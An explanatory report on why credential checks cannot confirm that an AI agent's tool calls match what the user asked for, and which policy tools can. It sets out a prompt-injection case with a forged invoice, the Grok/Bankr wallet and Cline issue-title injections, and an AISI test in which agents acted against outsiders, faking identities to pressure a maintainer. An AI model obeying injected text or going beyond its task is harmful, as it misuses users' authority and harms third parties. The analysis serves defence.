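# Can identity tools check what an AI agent is asked and what it does, and not only its credentials?

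## What does an identity system check when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox or paying a bill, and ordinary software carries them out. Many of these actions take effect on computers run by someone else, such as a bank, an email provider or an employer. These organizations rely on identity systems to check the credentials sent with each request. A credential is a token, key or certificate that shows who is making the request or what that party may do.

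Engineers designed most identity systems for people and conventional programs, and companies are still working out how agents fit in. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which only 21.9% of organizations give agents their own identity, 45.6% run them on shared keys, and the rest let them use a human employee's credentials. Many companies therefore have no good way to tell which agent made a call, and those that can tell still face other problems.

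Suppose a user tells an agent to pay a supplier's March invoice of £1,200. The user names the payee and the amount but expects the agent to find the account number in the invoice. When the agent opens the invoice, it finds a line that somebody has added, saying that the supplier's bank details have changed and giving an account number that does not belong to the supplier. The agent copies that number into a payment instruction and sends it to the bank.

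### From the user's message to the payment

Agents usually reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that sets the format of messages between an agent's software and those services. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 MCP servers in the Claude directory alone.

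The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), involves three pieces of software. The model produces text. The client runs the agent and passes messages to and from the model. The server stands in front of the service, here the bank's payment system. The client first requests a list of tools from the server. Each tool has a name, a description and an input schema, which formally defines the values the tool takes and their types. The client sends this list to the model along with the user's message. The model picks a tool and fills in the values, the client sends the request to the server, and the server carries it out and returns a result, which the client passes back to the model. The specification calls tools "model-controlled" because the model decides when to use them.

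A request of this kind is a tool call, and the values in it are its arguments. Paying the invoice takes at least two. The first fetches the file, and its result puts the whole text of the invoice, added line included, in front of the model. The second makes the payment, and on the wire it would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "make_payment",
    "arguments": {
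      "amount": 1200,
      "currency": "GBP",
      "to_account": "number copied from the invoice file",
      "reference": "March invoice"
    }
  }
}
```

A real call also carries some technical data about the client and the protocol version, and an access token travels beside it. The user's own sentence is not among the standard fields. The parties to this one payment therefore work from quite different material:

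| Party | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Model | The user's message, the list of tools, the full text of the invoice |
| Client | Everything the model receives, plus the tool call the model writes |
| Bank's authorization server | The user's login and consent, given some weeks earlier; nothing about this invoice |
| Bank's payment server | The access token, the tool name and the arguments |

The user may also be able to check a tool call. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that clients show its arguments before sending them. Neither is required, and a confirmation box helps only if the user knows the supplier's account number or looks it up.

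### Authentication, authorization and delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who a party is, from authorization, which determines what that party may do. The distinction matters because a party can pass one check and fail the other. For example, a bank may be sure which agent is calling and still refuse it a transfer.

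Agents complicate identity checks because they act for somebody else. Delegation means giving another party some of one's own authority. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish it from impersonation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. When a program impersonates a user, the service cannot tell the two apart and treats every request as the user's own. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token can name both the user, as its subject, and the program, in a separate actor field. A bank that receives such a token can record that the agent made the transfer on the user's behalf. South and colleagues consider delegation to an agent authenticated when an outside party can confirm that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that it has the permissions it needs.

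Practice is less settled than the definitions. In an April proposal, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing standards provide the components for representing these relationships, but no consistent way to do so across token types.

### Tokens, scopes and keys

Most of this relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of its next version, gives the example of a bank customer who lets a budgeting service read their transaction history. OAuth assigns four roles. In the invoice example, the user is the resource owner and the agent's software is the client. The bank's authorization server logs the user in, obtains consent and issues an access token. The bank's payment server is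 the resource server, which accepts the token and makes the payment.

What the token permits depends on its scope, a named permission attached to it, such as "may make transfers". A scope is a short string of characters. OAuth does not define any scopes, so each authorization server makes its own list. In the draft's example, a client that only needs to read asks for a read-only scope and gets a token that cannot change anything. Scopes can be broad or narrow, but they normally name a kind of operation. When the user connected the agent to the bank, the consent screen asked about transfers in general because the invoice did not exist yet.

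Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) treats a protected MCP server as an OAuth resource server. The client must attach its token to every web request, and the server must confirm that the token was meant for it, not for another service. An invalid or expired token gets one standard error. A token with too little scope gets a different one, and the client can then request more scope. Authorization is optional in MCP, however, so some servers run without it.

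Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds a copy can use. A thief who finds one in a log file can send requests to the bank as the agent. The usual remedy is to tie the token to a cryptographic key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues describe one way to do this in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. The client creates a private and a public key, and the authorization server binds the token to the public one. With each request, the client sends a new proof signed with the private key. The proof covers the web address and type of the request, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The server that receives the request checks the signature against the bound key, so a stolen token is useless without the private key.

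The proof covers the address and type of a request but not its body, which carries the arguments in an MCP tool call. Fett and colleagues deliberately left the body out to keep the scheme simple, and relied on the encrypted connection to protect it. They also state that a valid proof is not enough by itself to decide whether to grant access.

OAuth tokens record what a user has granted. A company that runs thousands of programs also needs to tell them apart, which is the purpose of workload identity. A workload is running software with one configuration and one purpose. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a widely used standard, gives each workload a name formatted like a web address, such as `spiffe://acme.com/billing/payments`. An authority inside the company signs a document containing that name, and the workload presents the document to any service it calls. The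 document is either a certificate, which has its own private key, or a token. The keys are short-lived and the system replaces them automatically, so a leaked key soon stops working. SPIFFE's guidance is to use certificates where possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can reuse it.

For an agent, workload identity establishes that the call came from the process the company deployed, on a machine the company trusts. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". The same process, with the same certificate, will pay the right account or the wrong one depending on what the model has just read.

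### Deciding and enforcing

Security engineers separate the component that decides whether to permit an action from the component that enforces the decision. An enforcement point is a place in the path of a call where software can allow, change, hold or block it. The rule it applies may come from elsewhere and may have been written long before the call.

OAuth deliberately makes this separation wide. In older designs, every server worked out the caller's rights for each request, so a company had to keep its policies synchronized across all its servers or have each of them consult a central one. In OAuth, as Hardt and colleagues describe it, the authorization server evaluates policy when it creates a token, and the resource server then only has to validate the token. This saves a lot of work, and little is lost when a budgeting service reads the same transaction history every morning. An agent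 is a harder case, because one scope can cover a thousand different payments, and the model composes each of them after the authorization server has made its decision. MCP lets a server narrow the gap by requiring an additional scope for particular arguments, but that extra permission is also a named scope.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that the authorization decision for agents should move to the moment of the tool call. They borrow the older security principle of complete mediation, under which a system checks every access at the point of use. Holding a credential is not enough, they say, because the right person must also have authorized this specific action, within the intended scope and in the present context. That seems like the right goal, but it leaves open what information the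 enforcement point would need to receive and where it should sit.

### Borrowed authority

The added line in the invoice is a prompt injection, which is text from another party that an agent reads as part of its task and then obeys as an instruction. It works because a model receives the user's message and the contents of files as the same kind of text. The attacker only needs to get words into something the agent will read, such as an invoice, an email or a web page.

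The agent becomes a confused deputy, the long-standing name for a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The attacker has no token for the user's bank account but doesn't need one, because the agent has one and uses the user's authority to do what the attacker wants.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorization for this reason, and they suggest tracing two separate paths through any agent system. The first shows how authority passes from user to company, from company to agent, and from agent to tool. The second shows where each piece of content came from and where it went. An email inbox or a file store lies on both paths, since an agent needs permission to read it and may then pick up hostile text from it. In the invoice case, authority passes validly from the user to the bank, and the fault is on the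 content path, where the account number came from a stranger.

### Four meanings of "verify"

Vendors and researchers all say that their systems verify agents, and they mean at least four different things by it.

1. **Is the caller genuine?** The service checks that the credential is real, current and meant for this service, that it belongs to the party presenting it, and that its scope covers this kind of operation. Everything described so far about tokens, keys and workload identity serves this purpose.

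2. **Is the call well formed and unaltered?** The server compares the arguments with the tool's input schema, so that an amount is a number and a required field is present. Encryption or a signature guards against changes on the way. Such a safeguard protects the message as the client sent it, and cannot detect a value that was already wrong when the model wrote it.

3. **Does the call obey written policy?** Here software tests the contents of the call against rules that somebody set down beforehand. South and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys a flight. The user could paste card details into the prompt and tell the agent to stick to a budget, which relies on the model behaving. They prefer a booking service that stores the card itself and enforces an explicit spending limit.

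4. **Is the call what the user asked for?** This is semantic verification: checking whether the meaning and effect of a call fit the request, beyond checking that the caller holds permission. The standard of comparison has to be expressed intent, which is what the user stated in a trusted message, since no software has access to what the user had in mind. Otsuka and colleagues put semantic intent verification first among five gaps that they think no current technology or regulation closes.

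The £1,200 transfer passes the first test. The payment server checks the token and finds that the bank's authorization server issued it, that it has not expired, that it names this payment server as its destination, and that its scope covers transfers. If the bank binds tokens to keys, the proof is signed by the right client. If the bank also asks for workload identity, the certificate belongs to the process that the user's company deployed. The caller is genuine and no credential has been stolen or forged. The bank would find the same if the money were going to the supplier.

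## Why do identity tools not read prompts or tool arguments?

The bank never compares the account number with what the user wanted, and the designers of its identity checks had reasons for leaving that comparison out. Engineers could revisit some of those reasons, such as the timing of consent, but others, mainly those about prompts, would remain however much the bank spent.

### Permission comes before the action

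In the bearer-token standard from the IETF, an internet standards body, an access token represents the scope, duration and other attributes of an earlier grant. In the invoice example, the user made that grant some weeks earlier. The agent's software may have renewed the token many times since, but each renewal relies on the same grant, and nobody asks the user about the supplier.

A bank could ask the user for approval later, when the agent requests permission. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards built on OAuth, has a procedure for this called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication. The agent sends its request to the bank's identity service, the service sends a prompt to the user's phone, and the agent receives a token only if the user approves. Otsuka and colleagues note that this suits agents because they often act long after the user has closed the app, but doubt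 that it can keep up with the number of requests agents make. That doubt is probably right for an agent that makes hundreds of small calls an hour, and less so for one that pays a few suppliers a month. Even then, the user would see an unfamiliar account number and would need some way to tell that it was wrong.

The permission is also coarse. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell explain in *RFC 9396* that a scope can express a request to read a user's profile but not a request to transfer 45 euros to Merchant A. With a separate scope for each possible payment, a bank with a million payees would need 120 billion scopes to cover every whole-penny amount up to £1,200. Their extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a client specify details such as the amount and payee when it asks for a token.

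In practice, permissions are often coarser than a scope for transfers. Otsuka and colleagues list several authorization failures for MCP, including that an agent, once authenticated to a server, implicitly gains access to every tool on it. MCP allows servers to demand extra scope, but this helps only if a server's developers have built it in.

### The same field means different things to different services

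One identity provider may serve a company's payroll system, email and customer database. This works because logins, keys and scopes look much the same everywhere, and each application handles the contents of its own requests. An argument called `to` holds an address in an email tool and an account number in a payment tool, so a rule that makes sense for one would be useless for the other.

Giving requests more structure does not remove the problem. Lodderstedt and colleagues concluded that an authorization server has no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests and tell whether the new one asks for more than the user has already approved, because each service defines its own fields. In one of their examples, a client with write access asks for read access. The server can agree because write access includes read access on that service. On another service the two permissions might be separate,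 and the same reasoning would give the client access that nobody had approved. They therefore advise against relying on simple comparison in most cases.

Signatures do not help with this either. *RFC 9449*, the IETF key-binding standard by Fett and colleagues, leaves the message body out of the signed proof but allows developers to add other information to the proof. A bank could use that option to cover the arguments, but the account number was already wrong when the agent's software signed it.

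The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has started to make some of this information easier to reach. It now requires headers, which are labels sent ahead of the message body, that give each request's method and name, and it supports custom headers for chosen tool parameters. A gateway between the agent and the bank could read the amount from a custom header without unpacking the message body. Somebody would still have to specify which amounts are acceptable for which payees.

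### Prompts are free text, and often private

Unlike tool arguments, a user's message has no named, typed fields. "Pay the March invoice" and "settle up with the supplier" could lead to the same tool call, while "do the same as last month" means something different every month. Access-control software tests definite values, so an identity provider would first have to interpret the message, most likely with another language model. As Otsuka and colleagues note, a model can produce different outputs from the same input. This is a drawback in an access-control system, which banks and auditors expect to give the same answer each time it gets the same request.

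The user's message may also lack the value that needs checking. If the bank had received the user's exact words, it could have confirmed the £1,200 but would have had no account number to compare. More generally, Surapani and colleagues write that planning steps, retrieved documents, earlier tool results and arguments written by the model can all come between the request and the action. Some of this material comes from strangers, and a tool that compares the action with the request has to account for it too.

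Even if the bank could interpret the conversation, it might not be appropriate for the bank to read it. A conversation that ends with a payment to a supplier may have begun with a medical bill or a plan to dismiss someone. Model Context Protocol (2026) sets out a design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the host, which is the application the agent runs in, and each server receives only the context it needs. The principle still allows the bank to receive a short statement of what the user asked for, if that counts as necessary context.

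A company-wide identity provider would be an even riskier place to collect prompts, because so many applications depend on it. Otsuka and colleagues note that every verification already leaves a record of when it happened and which service asked for it. Together, these records form a detailed map of what a company's agents do, even if no credential leaks. The map can be large, since one analysis they cite found 144 non-human identities for every human one in companies. Investigators need to link these events across agents and over time, but privacy requires keeping them separate, and they found no current framework that does both. Adding prompts to the records would make this conflict worse.

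This mattered less when people filled in payment forms themselves. A customer who logs in to a bank's website and types an account number is both the person the bank authenticated and the person who chose the number. A forged invoice can fool the customer too, but the bank is still carrying out the customer's decision. Surapani and colleagues point out that with an agent, the user who requested the task, the actor that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be separate. Identity tools still check the credentials, but the party that holds them may not be the one that chose the action.

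### What each kind of credential establishes

Agents may carry several kinds of credential, including some that were not needed for the invoice payment. OpenID Connect is a login layer built on OAuth that gives an application a signed statement, or assertion, that a user has logged in. A verifiable credential is a signed set of claims that its holder keeps in a digital wallet and can show to anyone who trusts the signer. In A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, an agent card is a public file in which an agent's operator lists its name, address, skills and login requirements. The operator may sign the card.

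| Mechanism | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token | An authorization server granted the client certain scopes for a limited time | Whether the user wants this payment, and where its account number came from |
| OpenID Connect assertion | A particular user logged in through a particular identity provider | What the user then asked for, and what the agent did |
| Key-bound token | The sender can produce a proof signed with the key tied to the token | Whether the arguments are right, and what caused the client to sign |
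| SPIFFE certificate | The caller is a process that the company registered and checked | What the process will do next, and what it should be allowed to do |
| Verifiable credential | A known issuer signed these claims about the agent | Whether this action is a proper use of the abilities or authority claimed |
| Signed agent card | The holder of the publisher's key signed this description, and nobody has altered it | Whether the description is true, and whether the agent will act accordingly |

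The checks behind these credentials vary. SPIFFE's reference software examines the process requesting a certificate before issuing one, including the user account it runs under and a fingerprint of its software image. A rogue program on the same machine therefore cannot get another program's identity just by asking for it. An agent card requires much less checking. The operator writes it, and according to Otsuka and colleagues no third party vouches for the model's origin, training or behaviour. A signature protects the card's contents whether or not they are true.

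Key-bound tokens can be misused even if nobody steals the private key. The IETF warns in its standard that hostile code inside the client can obtain fresh signed proofs while the client is online, even if the key is held in hardware and can't be copied. It also describes a bank employee who creates proofs on a bank computer and later uses them on another machine, which is possible unless the server requires each proof to include an unpredictable value. The signatures are genuine in both cases. Prompt injection achieves something similar without hostile code, because the client signs whatever request the model has produced.

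### The container and the content

Otsuka and colleagues extend their remark about workload identity to every current mechanism for authenticating agents. They argue that tokens, certificates and signed cards authenticate the container but not its content, meaning the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the system prompt in which the operator describes the agent's role, and the intent behind the agent's next tool call.

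An issuer ties a credential to something that should stay the same while the credential is valid, such as a key or a running process, but what the agent does depends on what it reads afterwards, and partly on chance. If injected text takes over in the middle of a task, the token still has a correct signature and the model still matches its recorded fingerprint. The identity system cannot detect that somebody else is now directing the agent, so the agent stays trusted. Otsuka and colleagues call it a category error to assume that correct cryptography implies a correct action. They argue that two more advanced techniques, hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs, do not remove the problem.

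This seems right about the next tool call, but the other two kinds of content are different. Otsuka and colleagues themselves describe a proposal that puts a fingerprint of the model's parameters and software version into its identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. An operator could fingerprint the system prompt in the same way. The model and the system prompt both exist before the agent starts work, so an issuer can record them. The invoice text reaches the agent only later, so no credential issued beforehand can cover it.

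They also write that authentication doesn't let a service decide whether an agent is authorized to take its next action. That is true of authentication alone, but the same report describes policy languages that test each call before it reaches the tool, so a company that writes such policies has at least a partial check. Their conclusion comes from a review of about 80 sources, which can show that the gap exists but not how often it leads to harm.

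The gap also makes mistakes harder to investigate. Otsuka and colleagues note that an MCP tool call contains no verifiable reference to the consent or policy decision that justified it, and that each tool logs its calls separately. After the wrong payment, an investigator at the bank would find a valid request but no explanation of why the agent made it.

Nik Kale, an engineer who contributes to IETF work on agent identity, similarly argues in SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026) that several frameworks published that year handle identity well, but that none establishes whether anyone wanted a request made.

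Kale traces the problem to Norm Hardy's 1988 account of a confused deputy. Hardy's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a directory of billing records. A user told it to save its output under the name of a billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file. A system could have prevented this by applying the user's permissions to any file the user named, since the user was not allowed to change billing records. The same fix would not work for the invoice, because the user is allowed to pay the account in the forged line.

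### Two agents that followed a stranger's text

In May 2026, someone took cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot of the AI company xAI, without stealing a key. The wallet came from Bankr, a service that makes transfers in response to ordinary posts on X and automatically creates a wallet for every account that interacts with it. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's explanation that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet".

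CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs what happened from posts and transaction records. The attacker posted a payment instruction in Morse code. Grok translated it in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot, and the bot treated the reply as an order and sent the attacker three billion tokens of a currency called DRB. Estimates of their value range from about $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker's post has since disappeared and CryptoSlate could not examine it, so its exact wording is unknown.

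Bankr correctly identified the account that wrote the reply but wrongly treated the reply as a decision to pay. It is hard to say whose intent Bankr could have checked, because Bankr's founder says nobody at xAI administered the wallet. Permissions were also partly at fault, because a stranger could expand the agent's authority. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker gave the wallet a membership token that unlocked its full transfer powers before using them.

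An earlier version of Bankr's software ignored replies from Grok for this reason. According to CryptoSlate, the developers lost that protection when they rewrote the agent, and they have since added a stronger one. Bankr says it has recovered about 80% of the money. A group representing the currency's holders says the attacker offered to return the money only after they had obtained his personal details.

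The other case comes from Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes an agent, running on Claude, that the company set up in December 2025 to sort problem reports on its page on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Any GitHub user could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine it ran on. Its permissions looked modest, because it could read the company's code but not change it, and could write only to the reports. However, it shared temporary storage with the job that published new versions of Cline's software, and that job held the publishing credentials. An attacker could therefore inject text into a report's title and reach those credentials in a few steps. Cline concludes that such a setup is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

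On February 17, 2026, an outsider used one of the publishing tokens to release an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline says an attacker could carry out the injection, but does not state outright that this attacker did. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites a security blog that says the token was stolen this way. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* also shows that an account it attributes to the attacker opened and closed a series of test reports over a period ending January 31. The injection therefore seems very likely. If it happened, GitHub would have seen its own authorized job running under its own credentials throughout.

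### Agents that exceeded their task with no attacker

An agent can misuse valid access even without injected text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported such a case in its *Incident Report* (2026). In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, they also took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations on the internet.

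Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Both companies have since released newer models. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

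AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not escaped from their test environment. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. The agents' access was therefore valid, but they misused it. Credential checks by the outside services would also have helped little, because the agent had opened its own accounts and could log in to them like anyone else. AISI's security team discovered the activity when it noticed unusual traffic leaving the system, and the maintainer stopped the malicious code by examining it.

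AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the difficulty of the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, but in others it broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse, as it usually did in such tests. It does not know how likely similar behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed they were still in a simulation. The incident shows that an agent can go beyond its task, but 10 runs in 122 is not a reliable estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

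*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a more everyday example. A coding assistant doing a routine code review could not find a configuration file, so it gathered settings from across the computer and leaked working passwords. Nobody had asked for the passwords, and the review did not require them.

### Where better credential checks would have helped

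The last stage of the Cline incident was an ordinary credential theft that ordinary precautions could have prevented. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, had reported the weakness privately on January 1, but Cline did not act until he published his findings on February 9. It then removed the vulnerable jobs within half an hour and began to replace its credentials. It replaced the tokens for two stores that distribute its editor extension, but for npm, which distributes its command-line tool, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The management page that staff used to confirm the change showed no active tokens.

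Eight days later the outsider used that npm token to publish an unauthorized version, which stayed available for about eight hours. LWN cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads. The version installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline describes OpenClaw as legitimate software that posed no security risk, while the blog that LWN cites stresses that it has full access to the user's system. Cline also audited every release on the two extension stores and found no unauthorized versions. The contrast suggests that much depended on cancelling one credential, although nobody knows whether the outsider tried the other tokens.

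Cline no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens. Its publishing job now uses OpenID Connect to prove its identity for each release, and every version carries a signed record of the source code and the job that produced it. With this setup, a token copied in early February would have been useless on February 17. An attacker who ran code inside the publishing job could still have released software under Cline's real identity. For that reason, the company also removed the agent that sorted reports and stopped using shared temporary storage in any job that handles publishing credentials.

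## How much of a tool call can fixed rules check?

Ordinary software can check the name and arguments of a tool call against fixed rules, without understanding any language. A fixed rule is a written policy that always gives the same answer for the same call and recorded state, so an auditor can rerun a decision months later and get the same result.

The most basic rules are in the tool's input schema, which can restrict the currency to a few codes, for example. A company can add limits on the amount, a list of approved recipients, and conditions on things outside the call, such as the time of day or the total paid so far this week. The account number in the forged line would pass the schema because it is a real account number in the right format. Whether it passes the company's other rules depends on which rules the company had set before the invoice arrived.

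### A payment policy in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), any customer of AgentCore, its platform for agents, has been able to apply Cedar policies to tool calls since March. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call against the customer's policies before allowing or refusing it.

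The gateway generates a vocabulary for these policies from its list of MCP tools. As AWS's *Schema constraints* explains, each tool becomes an action and each argument becomes a typed value, so text turns into a string and a whole number into an integer. A policy for the invoice payment, modelled on a refund example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
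  action == AgentCore::Action::"BankTools___make_payment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"the company's gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.currency == "GBP" &&
  context.input.amount <= 1500 &&
  ["supplier A's account", "supplier B's account"]
    .contains(context.input.to_account)
};
```

The gateway refuses any call that no policy permits, so a payment goes through only if all three conditions hold. A check can make two kinds of error. A wrong approval passes a call that should be stopped, and a wrong block stops a call that should pass. This policy makes both:

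| Payment the agent proposes | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| £1,200 to the account in the forged line | Refuse | Correct |
| £1,200 to the supplier's listed account | Allow | Correct |
| The same £1,200 again the next day | Allow | Wrong approval |
| £1,450 to the supplier for the £1,200 invoice | Allow | Wrong approval |
| £1,200 to the supplier, with confidential data in the payment reference | Allow | Wrong approval |
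| £1,200 to a new account that the supplier really has opened | Refuse | Wrong block |

The list of accounts stops the forged invoice, but the spending limit does not, since £1,200 is below it. The list works because somebody at the company confirmed the account numbers in a way the attacker could not influence. If the agent could add accounts to the list after reading an invoice, it would soon add the forged number.

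The policy also has no access to the user's message, so it treats £1,450 and £1,200 alike. A rule written for this request could allow only £1,200, but a person or a program would have to write a new rule for every request.

Even a simple rule can differ from what its author meant. The requirements in AWS's refund example limit refunds to $500 or less, but the policy tests for amounts under $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

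### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so it allows the second payment. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an extension that AWS released around the end of July. A Dogwood rule can check whether a certain call happened within a period, how often it happened, or what its amounts add up to. The software looks up the answer in a log of earlier calls and passes it to Cedar as one more value.

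One example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits a transfer only if an account lookup returned the same account number earlier in the session. A company could apply this to the invoice by requiring the account number to come from its own supplier register. The gateway would then refuse the forged number without a list in the policy, and a real change of bank details would take effect once staff had updated the register. But if the rule also accepted numbers from a tool that extracts them from invoices, the forged number would pass.

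Running totals are easy to get wrong because agents can make several calls at once. InfoQ reports an example from AWS in which a policy caps total transfers at $5,000 and three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any has finished. If the policy adds up completed transfers, it allows all three because the total is still zero at each check. Changing one word in the policy so that it adds up requested transfers would make it refuse the third.

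Rules can also check only part of the log. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can look back at most 24 hours and only within one session, so it would miss a second payment of the March invoice two days later. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history, so AWS warns that the limits these rules set are no defence against a determined caller. An attacker could exploit this through injected text if the agent can open new sessions itself, but probably not if ordinary code in the client sets the identifier. A bank can avoid the problem by checking its own ledger, which covers every session.

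History-based rules also lack one of Cedar's main advantages. Automated reasoning tools can analyse a set of Cedar policies before anyone uses them, but do not support Dogwood's conditions on past events. InfoQ reports that AWS created a separate language for this reason.

### Putting the payment into the token

The company's gateway can apply these policies, but the bank has to rely on the access token. With Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension by Lodderstedt and colleagues, the client describes a particular payment in a structured field called `authorization_details`. For the invoice, the field would contain roughly this:

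```json
[{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "GBP", "amount": "1200.00" },
  "creditorName": "The supplier",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "number copied from the invoice file" }
}]
```

The bank's authorization server shows these details to the user and asks for consent. If the user agrees, the server ties the details to the token and makes them available to the payment server, which can then refuse any other payment. The agent cannot change the amount or the payee after that.

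However, the client fills in the details before the user sees them, and here it takes the account number from the forged line. If the user approves without noticing, the payment server will enforce the attacker's account number.

The standard also lets an authorization server fill in missing details during consent, which may be more useful here. For example, the server can let the user select which accounts a client may read. A bank could similarly leave the payee's account blank and ask the user to choose from saved payees. The bank would have to define its payment type to allow this, because the standard leaves that decision to each type.

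Lodderstedt and colleagues' extension has been an IETF Proposed Standard since May 2023, but a client still has no standard way to find out which fields a bank expects. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, proposes that authorization servers publish a schema for each type of request. Under the proposal, a payment server could also reject a token that lacks detail and return the exact details it requires. Zehavi, who works at Raiffeisen Bank International, published the current version in June as an individual draft. It expires on December 16, 2026, and is not an IETF standard.

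### Argument rules in an agent's identity system

*Agent Identity Protocol* (Cao and Arango Gutierrez, 2026) combines argument rules with the agent's identity. It is easy to confuse with other proposals because several drafts share the abbreviation AIP, as Fane notes in one of them.

A company registers the agent and its public key. For every tool call, the agent then signs a token that contains the tool's name, the time, a random value and a fingerprint of the arguments. The signature therefore covers the arguments, unlike the standard proof for key-bound OAuth tokens. A proxy between the agent and its tools checks the signature and consults a policy file. The file lists the tools the agent may use and sets whether calls to each one are allowed, blocked or held for a person to approve.

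The policy can restrict an argument in only two ways, by setting a maximum length or a text pattern that the value must match. A pattern is good enough for a list of approved accounts but awkward for a spending limit. To cap a payment at £1,500, the author would have to describe the permitted digits:

```
^([0-9]{1,3}|1[0-4][0-9]{2}|1500)$
```

Patterns also apply to one argument at a time, so the limit cannot depend on the payee or on earlier payments.

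Under the draft's processing order, if a policy holds a call for approval, the proxy skips the argument patterns and the scan for sensitive data and sends the call straight to a human approver. If a company required approval for every payment, the proxy would no longer check payments against the company's list of approved accounts. This may be an oversight, because the draft also has the proxy remove sensitive data from the arguments before showing them to approvers.

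Cao and Arango Gutierrez name prompt injection as the main threat, and their list of permitted tools stops an agent from using a tool it never needed. But the list wouldn't stop the forged invoice, which requires only the payment tool that the agent must have. They submitted the draft as individuals on March 16, 2026, and no IETF group had adopted it. It expired on September 17, apparently without a successor.

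### Filtering what comes back

The checks described so far mostly decide whether a call may proceed. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a design that also controls what the agent receives in return. They call it Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE) because the checks happen outside the model's reasoning. They all work for Redpanda, a software company with a production version of the system, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

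The design starts with a connector, software that translates each tool call into terms a policy can use: who is acting, what operation they request, and which records and fields it affects. A call to an issue tracker might become "this agent requests to list these issues". The real credential for the tracker stays behind the boundary, where the agent cannot reach it.

Two policies then apply. The owner of the data writes one that sets the most any agent may do, and whoever builds an agent can write a second that narrows this further. In one example, the owner lets agents list issues and see certain fields. The agent's policy adds that the issues must belong to its team, sets a maximum of 100 records and names its own set of fields. The boundary combines the two as follows:

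- A record must satisfy both the original query and the team condition.
- The lower of the two record limits applies.
- The agent receives only fields that appear in both sets.

Each of these operations gives the same result in any order, and adding another restriction can never enlarge the result. These properties are the core of a proof that an agent's policy can never allow more than the owner's policy does. If T(S) is the set of exchanges that the owner's policy S allows, and T(S, A) is the set allowed when the agent's policy A also applies, then T(S, A) ⊆ T(S). The proof assumes that every call passes through the boundary, that the agent cannot choose its own identity, and that the connector describes the tool correctly. It does not cover an owner who adds a new permission, which can widen access.

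The boundary can refuse a call, hold it for an outside decision or let it through. Before a permitted call reaches the service, the boundary may narrow its query or remove values that the agent is not allowed to write. When the response returns, the boundary removes forbidden records, then removes forbidden fields, then masks sensitive values in what remains, all before the model sees any of it.

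### What the trials found

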